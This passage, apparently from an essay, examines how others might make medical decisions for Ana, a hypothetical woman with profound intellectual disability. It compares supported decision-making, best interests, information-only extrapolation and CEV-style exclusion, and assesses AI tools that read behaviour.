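A responsive supporter is not necessarily accurate. A helper who expects Ana to have a view about everything may act promptly on preferences she doesn't have. Watson acknowledges that inferring meaning from such behaviour is "ambiguous and subjective". She quotes advice from Stephanie Beamer and Mark Brookes to presume that everyone is communicating all the time, and to build people's preferences into choices and then into formal decisions. This works well for Ana's choices, since her liking for water can become a choice of pool, but formal decisions about surgery or money are much harder because they involve considerations she has never responded to.

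The researchers faced this problem when recruiting participants. People who knew the participants well consented on their behalf, but the participants also had to show by their behaviour that they were comfortable taking part, and the researchers had to respect any sign of refusal. This was a sensible compromise because it let supporters decide whether the research was acceptable and let participants stop it without understanding what research was.

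### Neil's tracheostomy

One of the factors Watson connects with responsiveness is the closeness of the relationship between the person and the supporter. *Supporting end of life decision making* (Watson, Wilson and Hagiliassis, 2017) examined it in decisions that included end-of-life care. *Disability Law* (Bailly, 2026) retells a case from Watson's later work with Hille Voss and Melissa Bloomer that shows how much close supporters can contribute.

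Neil had a profound intellectual disability and had developed pneumonia after food or liquid entered his lungs. A permanent tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe through which he could breathe, might have saved his life. He had had a tracheostomy three years earlier, and his mother remembered how much he had hated it. She had filmed him on her phone, and his support staff still had the house diary from that time. The group concluded that he would probably find another extremely distressing and decided against it. He died several days later with his parents and the house supervisor beside him.

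This is much better evidence than an imagined choice. The group had records made before anyone knew how they would be used, and people who had not known Neil at the time could check the others' memories against the video. But the records established only that Neil hated the tracheostomy, not that he would rather die than have one, and he may never have had a view about that. The group made that comparison for him. It may well have been right, but calling the result Neil's decision hides what other people contributed.

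Bailly cites the concern that supporters may interpret a person's wishes in a way that serves their own interests. Their interpretation also becomes harder to challenge if the law labels it the patient's own decision. A guardian who says he thinks the treatment would be too painful can be questioned about his judgement, whereas a supporter who says Ana has refused it seems only to be reporting her decision.

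Judges have sometimes distrusted such evidence altogether. In 1986, a New York court said that life and death should not depend on "the interpretation of a passing gesture". This is a good reason to reject a single frown as evidence, but a weaker one for rejecting a video, a diary and several witnesses who agree.

New York recognised supported decision-making by statute in 2022, but someone like Ana could hardly use its formal agreements. To make one, a person must understand that she is voluntarily entering an agreement with supporters she has chosen, and she must not have a guardian. Bailly suggests changing the law to allow informal agreements alongside guardianship, which would recognise a supporter's best interpretation of the person's wishes. The advantage for Ana would be that her guardian remained answerable for the decision while the people who knew her best had a recognised part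 in it.

### Judging what is good for her

A guardian who uses the best-interests standard can begin with goods that Ana can enjoy, such as comfort, attachment and play. He estimates how each option would affect them, adds the value of a longer life, and explains how he weighed these against each other. In the bathroom door decision, Ana's enjoyment of company counts for a lot and privacy for almost nothing, because she has never shown any interest in privacy.

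This approach is most useful when Ana's immediate reactions are a poor guide. If she clamps her mouth shut at the dentist's, a supporter who considered only that reaction would take her home with an infected tooth. The guardian can say that a few frightening minutes are better for her than weeks of pain. Supporters following the UN standard could reach the same answer because Ana also dislikes toothache. But the guardian can also justify vaccinating her against a disease she has never had, without having to find a preference that supports it.

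Its main weakness is that the guardian supplies the weights. Two guardians might both score the treatment at −6 for comfort, +2 for attachment because it may give Ana more time with her family, and +3 for play because it may give her more time in the pool. The first counts all three equally, gets a total of −1 and refuses the treatment. The second thinks attachment matters twice as much as the others, gets +1 and accepts it. They reach different decisions even though they agree on every fact about Ana. Her behaviour may suggest that she cares more about people than about comfort, but it is unlikely to show that she cares exactly twice as much.

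The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults because it thinks the standard replaces their will with somebody else's opinion. The history of guardianship justifies this worry. Officials in Washington could approve operations on women under the standard without considering what the women seemed to want. But a guardian can give Ana's reactions great weight and still decide on the basis of her interests, and English law requires decision-makers to consider a person's wishes and feelings when judging their best interests.

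The committee keeps best interests as a primary consideration for children. Ana's doctors could therefore have used that standard when she was 17 but not when she was 18, although she was no more able to decide. The age limit protects adults from being treated as children, which matters a great deal to those who can say what they want. It does less for Ana, whose supporters would have to make much the same judgement and describe it differently.

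### Adding only information

Another approach keeps only the first part of Yudkowsky's extrapolation, which is more knowledge. In Arbital's example, someone asks for orange juice without knowing that it is poisonous, and a helpful friend brings something else. Similarly, if Ana reaches for a glass of cleaning fluid, her carer takes it away because Ana would hate the effects of drinking it. The carer doesn't need to know what Ana would think of cleaning fluid if she understood chemistry.

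The procedure is to predict the consequences of each option and then how Ana, as she is, would respond to them when they came. The foresight needs to come from the carer. If a modeller gave the modelled Ana a vivid awareness of 12 weeks of treatment, she would need an idea of her own future and might dread every hospital visit in advance. The actual Ana would have no such dread before her first visit, so the modelled reaction would be a poor guide to hers.

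Ana's preferences do not have to be consistent, either. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A friend could still help by offering all three at once, finding out which gives the most enjoyment, or letting the person choose and making sure none is poisonous. Ana's carers can do all of this even if she picks music over a bath, a bath over a drive, and a drive over music.

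The main advantage is that all the likes and dislikes are Ana's own. It would also give a designer something to count on her behalf without inventing opinions, since Moret argues that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. The drawback is that Ana's volition would provide no input on a question that made no difference to her experience.

Comparing one experience with another is the difficult part. In the earlier calculation, the treatment was worth having only if one very bad day was less than about 4.1 times as bad as an ordinary day was good. Carers can learn something about such ratios by watching the trade-offs Ana already makes. Suppose she must stand under a cold shower for a minute before each swim. She dislikes it, but after a few weeks she walks to the shower by herself when a 30-minute swim will follow. When the pool cuts her swims to five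 minutes, she starts to refuse. For her, then, a minute of cold water apparently outweighs five minutes of swimming but not 30.

That is useful evidence, and Ana can provide it without language. But a cold shower is very different from a day of nausea, and she can connect the shower with the swim only because one immediately follows the other. The extra year would come months after the pain. Somebody else has to decide whether a good day next summer should count as much as a bad one now, because as far as anyone can tell, Ana has no view about it.

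### Relying on other people's concern

The last alternative would leave Ana out of CEV's extrapolation base. The system would extrapolate everyone else's volitions and protect her as far as those people would want after extrapolation. Yudkowsky suggests this for animals but wants powerless living humans included, so applying it to Ana goes against his proposal.

Nobody would then have to model Ana's opinions or risk creating an idealised adviser who despised her life. The people extrapolated would also be better informed than they are now. A brother who often misses the signs that Ana is in pain would, once extrapolated, know every time she was in pain. If he loves her, this could protect her better than a poor model of her own volition.

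Arbital concedes that the people building the system could use two of its reasons for leaving out animals, the risk of a permanent mistake and the risk of alarming wishes, to leave out the rest of humanity and extrapolate only themselves. It distinguishes animals from other people because animals aren't sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead, or likely to get angry about a lack of fairness. The same is true of Ana, so this argument from political power gives designers no reason to include her, except that her relatives might object on her behalf.

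Moret objects that anyone outside the base is protected only to the extent that those inside it care about them. He thinks they might not care enough, because people tend to show more concern for those who are close or similar to them, and because their treatment of farm animals shows how badly they can treat beings whose interests they discount. He also expects people to care more about excluded humans than about animals, so the objection is weaker for Ana than for a pig. But he points out that a base chosen many years ago according to what society then accepted would have left out many powerless humans.

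Supporters of exclusion can reply that wiser volitions would correct any neglect. Moret has a good answer, which is that there would be little reason to insist on leaving a group out if doing so made no difference to how the system treated it. People who think exclusion is important presumably expect it to affect the result.

Excluding Ana from the base would also place a burden on the people who love her. Arbital describes it as fair that people who care about animals should have to use some of their negotiating strength to protect them. Ana's mother would likewise have to use part of her own say to protect Ana, while the mother of a typical daughter could use all of hers on other things. A woman like Ana who had no family would depend on strangers being willing to use some of their say to protect her.

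Bargaining could make matters worse. Yudkowsky added a note in 2023 agreeing with Thomas Cederborg that designers shouldn't use one method of reaching agreement, in which everyone has a random chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. If 1 per cent of people wanted to make everybody else suffer, and the suffering were 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, that small chance would cancel the value of all the other possible outcomes. The majority would then have to concede almost anything to avoid a breakdown. They could give up little themselves by letting the cruel minority mistreat someone whose own suffering had no weight in the negotiation. Ana could therefore lose a great deal by having no weight of her own.

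### What AI tools can contribute

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a system that would learn from a patient's own writings to predict which treatment he would want. It might help the family of an unconscious man who had left 20 years of emails, but Ana has never written anything. A model trained on her care records would learn how the staff write about her. If it were trained on other people's choices instead, it would predict what a typical patient wants, and so would again substitute an unimpaired counterpart for Ana.

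Systems that read behaviour have more evidence to use. INSENSION, an EU-funded project, tried to recognise the signals of people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities. In *Multiple knowledge categorising behavioural states and communication attempts*, Cigale and Luštrek describe how it uses several cameras in a room to detect gestures and facial expressions. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the system also analyses sounds, and interprets patterns of behaviour as approval or disapproval of a situation. It can pass the result to other devices, so a disapproving sound might eventually change the music. CORDIS's *Increasing independence and a voice for the profoundly disabled* calls the platform a prosthesis for communication. Unlike the trustee Silvers and Francis imagined, it doesn't try to work out what is good for the person.

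The samples are small. In *Communication assessment in people with PIMD*, Engelhardt, Krämer and colleagues tested the project's questionnaire about individual signals with the caregivers of 21 people. A larger sample would help test the method, but it would not remove the need to learn each person's signals separately, because a sound that means pleasure in one woman may mean pain in another.

Accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nobody can ask Ana whether the software was right, so developers have to compare its output with what her caregivers think. A score of 90 per cent would mean that its output matched their judgements nine times out of ten. If they had always mistaken a grimace for a smile, the software would learn the same mistake and could still score 100 per cent.

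Even reliable labels would not prevent false alarms. Suppose Ana is distressed for 36 of the 720 minutes in a 12-hour day, and a system detects 90 per cent of those minutes but also wrongly reports distress in 10 per cent of the others. It would report about 32 minutes correctly and 68 incorrectly, so roughly two out of three reports would be false. This does little harm if a helper checks on Ana after each report. But if her doctors used the daily total to decide whether to continue treatment, they would think she was distressed for almost three times as long as she was.

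Eye-tracking may help people who can hardly move. The University of Geneva reported on a 2025 pilot study in which children with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities trained with it. They made progress in at least one of six skills, which included exploring faces and sharing attention with another person. This is encouraging, but the standard is low, because about 98 per cent of children would improve on at least one of the six if each score were as likely to rise as to fall by chance. A child may also look longer at a picture because it is attractive, frightening or new.

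As of 2026, such tools could probably help Ana most by keeping better records. Software could log how long she takes to relax after a hospital visit, or whether she makes fewer happy sounds in the following week, and people who know her could check the recordings. This would improve estimates of how bad the treatment was for her, but it would not establish how much pain an extra year of life is worth.

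### Five ways to decide about Ana's treatment

The table compares the questions a decision-maker would have to answer about the treatment under each method, including the unimpaired counterpart, and what they would have to know to answer them.

| Method | What it would ask | What the decision-maker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired counterpart | Would Ana accept the treatment if she had typical cognition? | What she would have come to believe about pain, death and the value of another year |
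| Interpreting her responses | Which decision best fits what she has shown that she likes and avoids? | How she has reacted to illness, hospitals and restraint, and which reactions matter most when they conflict |
| Best interests | Would the treatment make her life better overall? | The medical odds, the effects on her comfort, attachments and play, and how much weight each should have |
| Adding only information | Would the good experiences it made possible outweigh the distress it caused her? | How bad the treatment days and how good the extra days would be for her, and whether later days count equally |
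| Relying on others' concern | What would everyone else want for her if they were fully informed? | How much they would care about her, and what they would give up to protect her |
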